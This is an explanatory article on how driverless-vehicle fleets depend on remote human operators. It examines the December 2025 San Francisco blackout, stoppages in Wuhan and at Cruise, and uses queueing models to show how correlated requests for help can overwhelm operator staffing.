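# When remote operators become the bottleneck for autonomous vehicles

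## How a driverless vehicle asks a person for help

A driverless vehicle steers, brakes and accelerates using onboard hardware and software, which engineers call the automated driving system. Several companies run driverless taxis in American cities, led by Waymo, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet. Aurora runs driverless trucks. All of these companies also employ people at screens, often in another state and sometimes on another continent, who help when a vehicle meets a situation its software cannot resolve with enough confidence. The companies call these operators agents, assistants, specialists or tacticians.

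One operator can serve dozens of vehicles because most vehicles need no help at any given moment. This works as long as requests for help come at different times. But a single cause sometimes affects many vehicles at once, as a blackout did in San Francisco in December 2025, and the requests arrive together (correlated demand). Operators then cannot answer fast enough, and vehicles stand in traffic until someone gets to them.

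Most of what outsiders know about how driverless vehicles get help from people comes from Waymo's blog and a Senate inquiry. On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions to seven companies, and all seven replied. Their letters are unusually detailed, but the companies are describing their own products and withhold some of the numbers that matter most here.

### Assisting, driving and watching

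News coverage tends to lump together three jobs that need very different numbers of people.

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere answers a vehicle's question or suggests what to do, while the vehicle continues to drive itself. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with unusually arranged cones. The vehicle sends a question about which lane the cones close, and an operator answers.

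In remote driving, a person outside the vehicle steers, brakes or accelerates. Tesla allows this as a last resort. According to its letter to Senator Markey (26 March 2026), an operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph, for instance to move it out of a bad position without waiting for a field worker. Waymo wrote to the senator that it has never used remote driving. It does have a tool similar to remote driving, which lets a specially trained operator prompt a vehicle that has stopped on a fast road to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph and a fixed steering angle. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

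In continuous monitoring, a person watches a vehicle for the whole trip and has to notice trouble without being alerted. The standard example is the aircraft dispatcher, who follows a flight from start to finish. Waymo rejects that comparison for its own staff, who wait for requests and don't watch any particular vehicle. The closest equivalent on the road may be an old Chinese rule that required roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles. Human Progress (2026) describes the rule second-hand, and regulators have since loosened it. At Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, staff monitor the fleet as a whole, but an individual operator steps in only on request.

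Monitoring needs staff in proportion to the number of vehicles on the road. Remote driving occupies one operator for as long as the manoeuvre lasts. Remote assistance needs staff in proportion to the number of questions vehicles send, so a few people can cover a large fleet if questions are rare and short. But the number of questions can jump within minutes, even when the fleet stays the same size.

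### One request at a dark traffic signal

Waymo programmed its vehicles to treat a junction where the traffic lights have lost power as a four-way stop, where everyone halts and then goes in order of arrival. The vehicle usually does this without help, but Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it occasionally requests a "confirmation check" first. This is a confirmation request, in which the vehicle asks an operator whether its proposed action is right.

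Waymo does not say exactly what triggers a request for help at a dark traffic signal. Its general rule, given in a letter to Senator Markey (17 February 2026), is that the automated driving system (ADS) contacts an operator in an ambiguous situation where more context may help, "even if the ADS can confidently proceed". So a request may be for a second opinion and does not always mean that the vehicle is stuck. A dark junction could be ambiguous if a driver on the cross street hesitates, a pedestrian steps out, or a police officer starts waving cars through.

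The request goes to a pool of operators, and software assigns it to one who is free and certified for that type of request. The operator sees live video from the vehicle's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional view of what the vehicle has detected around it. The operator can also rewind the video, which should help at a four-way stop, where whose turn it is depends on who arrived in the last few seconds. At Motional, another robotaxi company, the vehicle sends a proposed plan with the request.

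Waymo describes the exchange as mainly questions and answers, so the operator often only has to pick from a few options, such as yes or no, or one lane or another. In harder cases, the operator can mark a lane as closed, ask the vehicle to use a particular lane or, in the most complex scenarios, propose a path. Motional's and May Mobility's letters describe a similar arrangement, in which the operator approves the vehicle's plan or suggests another. Confirmation at a dark signal is one of the simpler requests, but the operator still has to look at the junction before answering.

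The automated driving system then checks the operator's answer against current sensor data, and it can reject the advice or delay acting on it. In a video Waymo cites, an operator suggests a path, but the vehicle waits because a cyclist is about to enter it, then proceeds once the road is clear. The check can fail. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Markey's office, federal accident investigators found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from an operator.

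After that the operator returns to the pool, and the next request may come from a different vehicle in a different city. Waymo wrote that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", including the network delay and the time the operator takes to review the scene and respond. The senator had also asked for the worst case, which is what matters in a blackout, but Waymo did not give it in its reply.

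While the request is open, the automated driving system remains the driver. It keeps processing sensor data, and if the cross traffic clears, it may be able to proceed without an answer. Waymo wrote that the vehicle resolves the "vast majority" of its requests this way before an operator replies. If so, Waymo needs far fewer operators, because a request that lapses takes little or no operator time. But Waymo gives no percentage, and an average over ordinary days is a poor guide to a blackout. A delivery van blocking a lane eventually drives off, while a traffic signal can stay dark for hours and the next dark one may be a block away. InsideEVs reported that when answers came late in San Francisco, the cars froze while they waited.

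A vehicle that stops to wait for help has paused its trip, but one that cannot continue should reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stopped state. Typically it pulls off to the side of the road, as in Zoox's example of an automated pullover. Aurora requires that the safety of its trucks not depend on an operator responding, so a truck that gets no response would make a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the freeway. If nobody can solve a Motional vehicle's problem remotely, the vehicle stays in a minimal risk condition and the company may send a field worker. A vehicle in this condition may still be in other people's way, because "minimal risk" refers only to the danger of a crash.

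### Why companies build in the questions

For a single vehicle, asking for help costs little compared with a collision. Suppose (these figures are invented) that a ten-second wait costs everyone involved ten cents in total, and that a collision at a junction costs $100,000. Asking is then worthwhile whenever the operator's look at the scene cuts the chance of a collision by more than one in a million, so a careful engineer would have the vehicle ask fairly often. In a post that CleanTechnica republished (2025), Waymo says it set up its confirmation checks out of caution.

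The calculation uses a fixed ten-second wait, but the wait stays fixed only while operators are free. When hundreds of vehicles ask for help within the same few minutes, each extra request lengthens the wait for the others, and a vehicle that stands at a junction for several minutes may hold up a bus or an ambulance. An engineer who weighs only one vehicle's risk against that vehicle's delay will miss these effects.

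It also mattered much less when fleets were small. With fifty vehicles in a city, a blackout could produce at most fifty questions at once, and a handful of operators could clear them in a few minutes. IoT Insider reported that Waymo gave a similar explanation, saying the blackout exposed limits in processes it had designed during its early deployment.

Early software also needed help with more situations. Motional wrote that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual static obstacles, and that the share is now about 6%, after improvements in lane changing and other avoidance manoeuvres. These are shares of all interactions, so they do not show how far the total fell. Motional can also use the plans that operators have reviewed as training data, which gives a company another reason to keep asking operators for help for a while.

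After the blackout, Waymo announced a fleetwide update to let its vehicles cross dark signals "more decisively" (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). The vehicles may therefore make the request described above less often now than in December 2025.

### Seventy operators, three thousand vehicles

Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026) that about 70 operators are on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per operator. Roughly half of the operators work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines.

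Many of the 3,000 vehicles are parked or charging at any given moment, so each operator supports fewer vehicles in service than the fleet-wide ratio suggests. Waymo's fleet drives over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles in an average hour. If a vehicle in service averages 15 to 20 mph including stops, a reasonable assumption for city traffic, then 1,200 to 1,600 vehicles are in service at once, or about 20 per operator. The ratio would be higher at busy hours.

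Fewer than 70 people may be free to answer a question about a dark traffic signal. The 70 include the Event Response Team, a group of senior staff in the United States who deal with collisions, the police and towing. Operators can also take only the types of request that their certificates cover.

Waymo has 70 remote operators on duty at a time, but Jalopnik mistakenly wrote that it employs only 70. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one seat filled around the clock takes more than four people working 40-hour weeks. Seventy seats would need about 300 people.

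The fleet has grown since February:

| Date | Waymo's fleet | Vehicles per operator if 70 are on duty |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 3,000 | 43 |
| September 2026 | over 3,800 | 54 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | 64 |
| End of 2027 (planned) | 20,000 | 286 |

The September figure comes from Jalopnik, the November figure from two recall filings with the federal road safety regulator, as reported by AutoSpies (2026), and the plan for 2027 from Claims Journal (2026). None of the three gives a new count of operators, so the right-hand column uses an old count, and Waymo may well have hired more since. To keep the February ratio with 20,000 vehicles, Waymo would need about 470 operators on duty.

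Waymo says it will not need to keep the ratio. It told the senator that requests do not grow in proportion to miles driven because better software has materially reduced the number of requests per mile, and it expects this to continue. That is plausible under normal conditions but less reassuring for a blackout, when the problem is how many vehicles request help within the same few minutes.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles ask for help, so nobody outside them can check the figure. Waymo tracks it by city and time of day and uses it to plan staffing, but considers it a trade secret. The public knows roughly how many operators and vehicles there are, but not the rate of requests that connects the two numbers.

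### Load, utilisation and saturation

Three terms describe how close a group of operators is to its limit. All three depend on the answer time, which is how long a request occupies an operator, excluding any wait for an operator to become free.

The offered load is the number of requests per minute multiplied by the answer time in minutes. It gives the average number of operators a company would need if no request had to wait. Utilisation is the share of their time that operators spend answering requests. Saturation occurs when requests arrive faster than the operators together can answer them.

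Suppose 70 operators can all handle the same requests, 60 requests a minute need a person, and each takes half a minute to answer. (The request rate and answer time are invented, since the companies publish neither.) The offered load is 60 × 0.5 = 30 operators, so utilisation is 30 out of 70, or 43%, which looks comfortable. Each operator can answer two requests a minute, so the group becomes saturated above 140 requests a minute. With 1,400 vehicles on the road, requests reach that limit if one vehicle in ten asks for help in a given minute.

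Zoox told the senator in its letter that it tracks how busy its operators are in real time, and that when necessary it brings in more operators, transfers work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available.

Slower answers can also strain the operators, even if the rate of requests doesn't rise. If the scenes become more confusing and an answer takes a full minute, the same 70 operators can answer only 70 requests a minute. The ordinary 60 requests a minute would then keep them busy 86% of the time.

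## The San Francisco blackout and other mass stoppages

On Saturday 20 December 2025, about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city, lost power (Fortune, 2025). Officials blamed a fire at a PG&E substation, although some customers had lost power earlier in the day. Traffic signals went dark over a large area, and hundreds of Waymo vehicles reached them within the same few hours. Many stopped at junctions with their hazard lights blinking.

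Two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, give most of the detail. On 30 January 2026, Waymo (2026) answered a judge's questions about the evening. The city replied on 13 February with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which the agency wrote with the fire, police and emergency departments. Neither side was neutral, since Waymo was arguing against new rules and the city was asking for them. The city also relied on records that its staff had not kept to measure trouble with driverless vehicles.

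### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

The timeline below combines Waymo's filing with three press reports. Mass Transit's *Holiday S.F. power outage disrupts trains, leaves Waymos stalled on darkened streets* (2025) gives the time of the fire, and Mission Local (2025) gives the time of Waymo's public notice. The text messages between the mayor and Waymo come from a San Francisco Chronicle article that appears in Mass Transit as *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

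| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic signals go dark, and Waymo's vehicles cross them without notable trouble |
| About 2:15 PM | Fire breaks out in the substation |
| About 3 PM | Waymo starts recalling vehicles because its own sites have lost power |
| 4 PM | Waymo tells the Chronicle that it is still serving the city |
| About 5 PM | Confirmation requests rise markedly above normal, and answers slow down |
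| 5:46 PM | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive about a car blocking a fire truck |
| About 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| Shortly after 7 PM | Waymo announces the suspension |
| 8:24 PM | The co-chief executive texts the mayor that all the places he reported are clear |
| Sunday afternoon | Waymo resumes service outside the areas that are still dark |

So the operators kept up for several hours. Waymo's filing does not explain why requests rose sharply at about 5 PM rather than at 2:30. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, gave a partial answer at a San Francisco Board of Supervisors hearing on the blackout on 2 March 2026. According to The Voice of San Francisco, he blamed the scale of the outage as it lasted into the evening, combined with the software's caution at fully dark signals. Nightfall may also have contributed, though this is a guess based on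 the timing. The sun sets in San Francisco just before 5 PM in late December, and a junction with no working lights and many hesitating drivers is probably harder to interpret at night.

Some vehicles were in the way much earlier. The first fire crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 PM and found a Waymo vehicle blocking traffic. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) reported that at about 2:30 PM someone complained to 311, the city's non-emergency line, about a robotaxi standing at a dark signal on Geary Boulevard. If Waymo is right that requests stayed near normal until about 5 PM, a backlog of requests cannot explain these two stops.

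Waymo began the 3 PM recall because its own buildings had no power, not in response to the dark traffic signals, and it kept taking passengers for almost three more hours. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the company should have suspended service as soon as its vehicles started having trouble. That is easier to see in hindsight. Waymo told the hearing that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had proved too optimistic.

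Suspending the service also did not clear the streets, because it only stopped new rides. Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at Waymo, told the supervisors that the company let passengers finish their trips. Each vehicle then had to park or drive back to a depot, often past more dark signals. Reports to the city about vehicles in the way peaked between 6 and 8 PM, after the suspension.

It is unclear whether the mayor's intervention caused the suspension. Lurie said he called Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, and asked her to get the cars off the road immediately, and that Waymo complied. He sent his first text nine minutes before the suspension. But that evening he was still asking whether the cars were completely off the roads, and Mawakana apologised for a "disconnect", because her staff were supposed to have told him.

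### What the counts measure

Waymo counted 829 vehicles that drove in the affected area between noon and 11 PM, though not all at once. They made up most of the city's fleet, which Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell put at 800 to 1,000. Waymo's whole fleet was then a little over 2,500 vehicles, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). One substation fire therefore affected up to a third of the vehicles that Waymo's operators looked after.

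Waymo also reported that its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, an average of eight or nine for each of the 829 vehicles. This is good evidence that the software could usually handle a dark junction, but it does not show how many of the crossings came after a wait for an operator.

The most widely quoted figure is the 1,593 stoppage events that Waymo logged in the affected area between noon and 11 PM. California defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside assistance. Several reports incorrectly counted these events as vehicles. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but only 829 vehicles were in the area. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo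 on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, correctly described the figure as stoppages of at least two minutes.

Each vehicle had just under two stops on average, but the stops may have been unevenly distributed. Nearly every vehicle may have stopped once or twice, or 300 vehicles may have stopped five times each while the rest had no stops. Waymo has not published the number of vehicles involved.

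Waymo warned that not all 1,593 stops had to do with dark signals, and that some may have come from erratic human drivers, congestion or a difficult merge. It also argued that nobody can tell whether a vehicle needed help to proceed unless an expert reviews the stop. These caveats are reasonable, but the obvious check would be to compare the figure with stops on the same streets on an ordinary Saturday, and Waymo treats its routine stoppage data as confidential. The city has only a rough substitute. It identified 42 reported incidents with driverless vehicles between 2 PM and midnight on the day of the blackout, against six on the previous Saturday.

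The count also excludes shorter stalls, such as a vehicle hesitating at a junction for 110 seconds. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), which has an obvious interest in the matter, pointed out that stalls much shorter than those counted can cause long tailbacks when the traffic lights are out and nobody is sure whose turn it is.

Every counted stop lasted at least two minutes, so the vehicles were stopped for at least 53 hours in total. The true total must be higher, but nobody outside Waymo can say by how much.

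More than 96% of the stops ended when the vehicle drove on by itself. That percentage sounds better than it is, because a vehicle that blocked a junction for half an hour before driving off counts the same as one that moved after two minutes.

In the remaining cases, someone had to retrieve the vehicle in person. SFCTA reports at least 63 manual retrievals. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 vehicles and that first responders moved two more. City records show that first responders moved a vehicle in at least four cases, and the city believes its staff were too busy to record others. Waymo's retrievals include vehicles parked out of the way of traffic, so fewer than 63 may have been blocking anyone.

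### An ambulance, two fires and a hotline

In the worst documented delay, an ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo vehicle stopped it near Natoma and 7th Streets. Dispatchers had sent the ambulance out at 5:14 PM. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 PM to ask the company to move the car, and again at 5:55 PM to ask when a field team would arrive.

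Autonomous vehicles delayed fire crews twice. At the substation, firefighters had to move a vehicle before other units could get in. The second delay was at a fire in Chinatown, which the city reported at 5:32 PM. The first unit got there in four minutes, but a Waymo vehicle was blocking Grant Avenue and held up another unit. The city had sent messages at 5:32 and 5:37 PM telling robotaxi companies to avoid the area. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 PM and was still on hold ten minutes later.

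Between about 3 and 8 PM, dispatchers made 31 calls to this hotline and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The same dispatchers were also answering the city's 911 calls, which numbered 3,978 that day against an average of 2,785. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the emergency department, told the hearing that first responders were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the company.

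Dispatchers call the hotline to reach a person, while vehicles at dark signals send requests for confirmation to a separate queue. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests for remote assistance had delayed answers on the hotline as well, but did not explain how. The two queues may share staff, since the Event Response Team, which deals with the police, is among Waymo's remote operators. Or the hotline may have had too many calls of its own.

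The hotline had already failed once before the blackout. On 8 June 2025, when the city had activated its emergency centre, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that Cooper conceded at the hearing that Waymo "did not perform well". But the blackout exposed a weakness that the company could have known about for six months.

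In seven of the city's 42 incidents, stationary Waymo vehicles also blocked the buses and trams of Muni, the city's transit system, and one Muni vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The Waymo vehicles often stood in groups. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, mentions six at a junction in Fisherman's Wharf and seven at Alamo Square.

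The grouping of stalled cars may also explain why the city received only 42 reports when there were 1,593 stops. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who founded iRobot, told Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell that people drive around a single stalled car and call 311 only once several have piled up.

It is unclear how much of the evening's gridlock Waymo caused, because trains had stopped, signals were out across much of the city, and human drivers were also getting stuck. In its filing, the city acknowledges that it cannot separate the effect of the vehicles from that of the blackout, and that most of the extra 911 calls were unrelated to the vehicles. The incidents involving the ambulance and the fire crews are stronger evidence, because the records show a particular vehicle in the way at a particular time.

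### What Waymo did not disclose

At a conference before the commission's judge on 9 January 2026, Waymo refused to say even how many stops there had been, citing confidentiality. It published the number three weeks later and called this a voluntary exception.

Waymo has still not disclosed how many confirmation requests its vehicles sent that evening. In its filing, the company wrote that requests "markedly" exceeded their usual volume, which could mean twice or twenty times as many. It described response times only as "longer than typical" and did not say how many vehicles were waiting at dark junctions. At the hearing, company representatives also declined to say how long vehicles had obstructed traffic.

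The number of operators on duty on the evening of 20 December is also missing. Press reports of the hearing mention 70, but that is Waymo's worldwide figure from February 2026. Jain told the supervisors that Waymo can add operators to meet demand. He did not say whether it did so during the blackout or, if so, how long that took.

Waymo's filing covers only the affected part of San Francisco, so it does not show whether vehicles in other cities waited longer for help. Because the same operators serve every city, a routine request from a vehicle in Phoenix or Los Angeles should have had to wait behind the San Francisco requests, unless the software gave it priority. If vehicles elsewhere did wait longer, the blackout affected a wider area than the one that lost power.

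### Did the mobile networks fail?

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that, in the days after the blackout, many self-driving experts outside Waymo suspected instead that the vehicles had lost contact with their remote operators. The vehicles connect to operators over mobile networks, which the power cut had also disrupted. If the experts were right, the number of operators on duty would not have mattered.

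The idea is plausible, since mobile phones may stop working in a power cut. The utilities commission's guide *Potential Impacts on Telephone Service during De-Energization* explains that this depends on the backup power at the transmitter sites. Waymo partly confirmed the idea at first. On 22 December a spokesperson wrote to the San Francisco Standard that the outage's "impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. A day later, Waymo published an account that attributed the delays to a concentrated spike in requests and did not mention connectivity. The January filing and the company's statements at the hearing also attributed the delays to the volume of requests.

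The evidence favours too many requests as the main cause. Waymo says requests rose far above normal, and a vehicle without a connection cannot send one. Waymo also had a reason to blame the mobile network, which belongs to other companies, rather than a shortage of operators, which is its own responsibility. Koopman, an outside observer, reached the same view, telling Fortune that he saw an "operational management failure" in which the company could not handle so many vehicles needing help at once, and no sign of a software failure in the cars.

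But all of this depends on Waymo's description of data that nobody else has seen. The timing is also inconclusive. A transmitter site with a backup battery keeps working after the power goes out, so a site whose battery lasted two or three hours would have failed at around 5 PM, just when the requests piled up.

Both things could easily have happened together. Over a weak connection, video reaches the operator slowly or in poor quality, so each answer takes longer and the same operators get through fewer requests. The spokesperson first mentioned "some delays", not lost contact, which would fit a weak connection quite well. Waymo could resolve the question by publishing when the vehicle sent each request, when the request arrived, when an operator opened it and when the answer reached the vehicle.

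The stoppages probably had other causes too. The Taxi Workers Alliance included a photograph of at least ten Waymo vehicles queuing on a stretch of Broadway with a stop sign and no traffic light. Its representative, a taxi driver, says that Waymo vehicles sometimes fail to enter a congested junction even when they could. This is one driver's experience, but it is consistent with Waymo's statement that congestion caused some of the stops. One waiting vehicle can also block several others that do not need remote help.

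William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance. He thought the vehicles could have avoided the jams if they had been allowed to cross without the extra human confirmation. Waymo's software update after the blackout was a step toward allowing this.

### Wuhan and Cruise

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service owned by the internet company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. Police received the first reports at 8:57 PM, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer said at least 100 vehicles were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and were still investigating the cause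 on 1 April.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of a ring road. He called customer service repeatedly and got no answer. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car mentioned a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded, and a 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. He could have opened the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped robotaxis.

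In Wuhan, unlike San Francisco, the reports mention nothing unusual on the streets that evening, such as dark traffic signals or a flood, that would have made a hundred vehicles unsure what to do. They stopped because something they all depended on had failed. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a communication breakdown between the vehicles and Baidu's central systems was more likely than a fault in the driving software. He was judging as an outsider, mainly from the fact that so many vehicles had stopped at once.

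A breakdown in communication could still mean either that the mobile connection failed or that it worked but the computers at the other end did not respond. Companies use the phrase "network issue" for both, so the message does not show which occurred. If a large city's mobile network had failed, ordinary phone users would probably have noticed too, but the passenger in Wang's report was able to use his app and make calls. This is weak evidence that the fault was in Baidu's own systems.

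Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had similar trouble in San Francisco earlier and blamed connectivity for stalls in 2022 and 2023. City officials had trouble checking such explanations. The officials complained in the City & County of San Francisco's presentation *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (7 August 2023) that Cruise did not disclose how long its unexpected stops lasted. In the city's own records, incidents lasted from minutes to hours.

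The length of the stoppage would have helped explain it. A vehicle that briefly loses its connection should recover within minutes of getting it back, so a stop of several hours needs further explanation, such as a vehicle that could not restart by itself or a field team that was slow to arrive. The public learned little more before Cruise stopped operating. Regulators revoked its permit after one of its vehicles dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and General Motors later closed the business.

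### Three failures that look alike on the street

A stopped robotaxi blocks the bus behind it whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. Hiring more remote operators helps only if operators were the bottleneck.

| | Which vehicles stop | When they move again | Would more operators help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few operators | Those with an unanswered question, and those stuck behind them | Gradually, as operators work through the requests | Yes |
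| Lost link | Those with a question, or all of them if the software needs a constant connection, but only where reception fails | When the connection returns or the vehicle leaves the area | No |
| Central system fault | Potentially every vehicle that depends on the system, in any street | When the company repairs or restarts the system | No |

In San Francisco, some vehicles completed thousands of crossings while others waited, and nearly all the stopped vehicles eventually drove on. This is the pattern to expect from a shortage of operators. In Wuhan, many vehicles stopped with no apparent reason to request help, which suggests a central fault or a lost link. Cruise said that the link failed in its stoppage, but there is little other evidence.

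One category of stoppage can also lead to another. Suppose a central system fails for ten minutes and 500 vehicles stop. When the system recovers, many of them may be in odd positions, surrounded by angry drivers, and may all need help at once. A fault unrelated to operators would then create a queue for them. Something similar could happen when a mobile network recovers after a blackout.

The total number of stops is therefore a poor guide to whether a company has enough operators. One would need to know, for each stop, whether the vehicle sent a request and whether that request reached anyone.

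### Stoppages later in 2026

Waymo had two more disruptions in San Francisco in 2026 that do not fit the table. On 4 July, dozens of its vehicles got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio after the Golden Gate Bridge fireworks. Some ran out of battery and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's AI incident register entry *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that one vehicle drove over a lit firework and caught fire. Waymo blamed the congestion. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that Mayor Lurie took the matter up with the state.

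An operator can tell a vehicle which lane to take but cannot charge its battery, so the vehicles on 4 July needed either an earlier decision to leave the area or tow trucks nearby. As in the blackout, a single cause trapped many vehicles in the same place, but the fireworks, unlike a substation fire, were scheduled in advance.

Heavy rain flooded streets in the Bay Area on 18 November 2026, and Waymo paused its service there at about 11 AM. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* lists two vehicles in trouble, one blocking a flooded junction at Oak and Cole Streets and another disabled on Bayshore Boulevard. Waymo said that it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before the pause. This may partly explain why the entry lists only two vehicles, since fewer were on the road to get stuck or ask for help. But forecasters had predicted the storm,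 whereas Waymo had no such warning of the fire in December 2025.

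## How requests pile up faster than they are answered

As long as vehicles need help at different times, the number of open requests stays close to its average, so a company can staff for that average plus a modest reserve. But when a blackout affects many vehicles at once, that average doesn't reliably predict the number of requests.

### What a shared cause does to the average

Suppose a fleet has *N* vehicles, and at any given moment each needs help with probability *p*. On average, *Np* vehicles need help. If vehicles need help independently of one another, the variance of that number (the average squared distance from its mean) is *Np*(1 − *p*). The square root of the variance, the standard deviation, gives the typical size of a fluctuation.

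A shared cause adds to the variance through every pair of vehicles. Let *r* be the correlation between any two of them, where 0 means that one vehicle's need for help reveals nothing about another's, and 1 means that either all need help or none do. Each vehicle forms a pair with *N* − 1 others, and each pairing contributes *rp*(1 − *p*), so the total is

$$\text{variance} = Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)r]$$

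If each of 800 vehicles has a 1% chance of needing help, the mean number needing it is 8. If the vehicles are independent, the variance is 7.9 and the standard deviation is 2.8, so between 5 and 11 vehicles need help about two-thirds of the time. If *r* is 0.05 instead, the bracket becomes 1 + 799 × 0.05, or about 41, and the standard deviation rises to 18. The increase is this large because the correlation, though negligible for any two vehicles, applies to almost 320,000 pairs.

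The number of vehicles needing help can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 18 around a mean of 8 has to come from occasional very high values. For example, the figures would fit a pattern in which about 7 vehicles need help at 999 moments out of 1,000 and about 570 at the other one. A manager who had seen only the 999 typical moments would reasonably conclude that a dozen operators were enough.

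This also makes *r* hard to estimate. A company that calculates it from several months of records without a blackout will get a value close to zero, which is correct for those months but useless for planning.

Merging fleets makes demand for operators much steadier if vehicles need help independently of one another. With 80,000 vehicles instead of 800, the mean number of requests is 800 and the standard deviation is 28, so a typical fluctuation falls from 35% of the mean to 3.5%. But if requests from every pair of vehicles have a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation is about 1,780, still more than twice the mean.

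Waymo's situation is somewhere in between, because a substation fire in San Francisco doesn't knock out traffic signals in Phoenix. Suppose ten cities have 800 vehicles each, with a correlation of 0.05 between vehicles in the same city and none between cities. The mean is 80 requests and the standard deviation is 57. Sharing operators across the cities is a large improvement on ten separate pools, because operators who normally answer requests from the nine quiet cities can help with the tenth. Sharing doesn't give this protection when a cause reaches every city at once, such as a faulty software update.

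### An ordinary evening with ten operators

The examples from here on use an invented fleet of 800 vehicles and 10 operators, who take 30 seconds on average to answer a request. The fleet is about the size of Waymo's in San Francisco at the time of the blackout. The other numbers keep the arithmetic simple. At Waymo's ratio, a fleet this size would have about 19 operators.

On an ordinary evening, each vehicle sends one request per 60 minutes of driving. The fleet therefore sends 800 ÷ 60 = 13.3 requests a minute, and the offered load is 13.3 × 0.5 = 6.7 operators. Together the ten operators can answer 20 requests a minute, so their utilisation is 67%.

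Some requests still have to wait, because even independent requests sometimes bunch up by chance. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out how often this happens for telephone exchanges in the 1910s, and call centres still use his Erlang C formula to set staffing levels. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies it to remote operators. With *c* operators and an offered load of *A*, the share of requests that wait is

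$$C=\frac{\frac{A^c}{c!}\cdot\frac{c}{c-A}}{\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{A^k}{k!}+\frac{A^c}{c!}\cdot\frac{c}{c-A}}$$

Each term *A*ᵏ/*k*! is the relative likelihood that *k* operators are busy and at least one is free. The numerator is the relative likelihood that all of them are busy, with a queue of any length. In the example, the numerator is 143 and the sum in the denominator is 678, so the share is 143 ÷ (678 + 143), or 17%.

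The mean wait is *C* times the answer time, divided by *c* − *A*, or 0.175 × 30 ÷ 3.33 = 1.6 seconds. This average includes requests that an operator takes immediately. Requests that have to queue wait about 9 seconds on average.

The wait grows slowly at first and then very fast as the vehicles ask more often:

| Driving time per request | Requests per minute | Utilisation | Share that wait | Mean wait |
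|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 13.3 | 67% | 17% | 1.6 seconds |
| 50 minutes | 16 | 80% | 41% | 6 seconds |
| 45 minutes | 17.8 | 89% | 64% | 17 seconds |
| 40 minutes | 20 | 100% | Formula no longer applies | Formula no longer applies |

So the operators go from comfortable to overwhelmed when requests rise by only half.

Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently and at a steady average rate, and that answer times follow an exponential distribution, with many short answers and a few long ones. It assumes that any operator can take any request and that no request lapses while it waits. It also treats the supply of new requests as unlimited, however many vehicles are already waiting. This last assumption causes little error when 7 of 800 vehicles are standing still, but a large one when most of them are.

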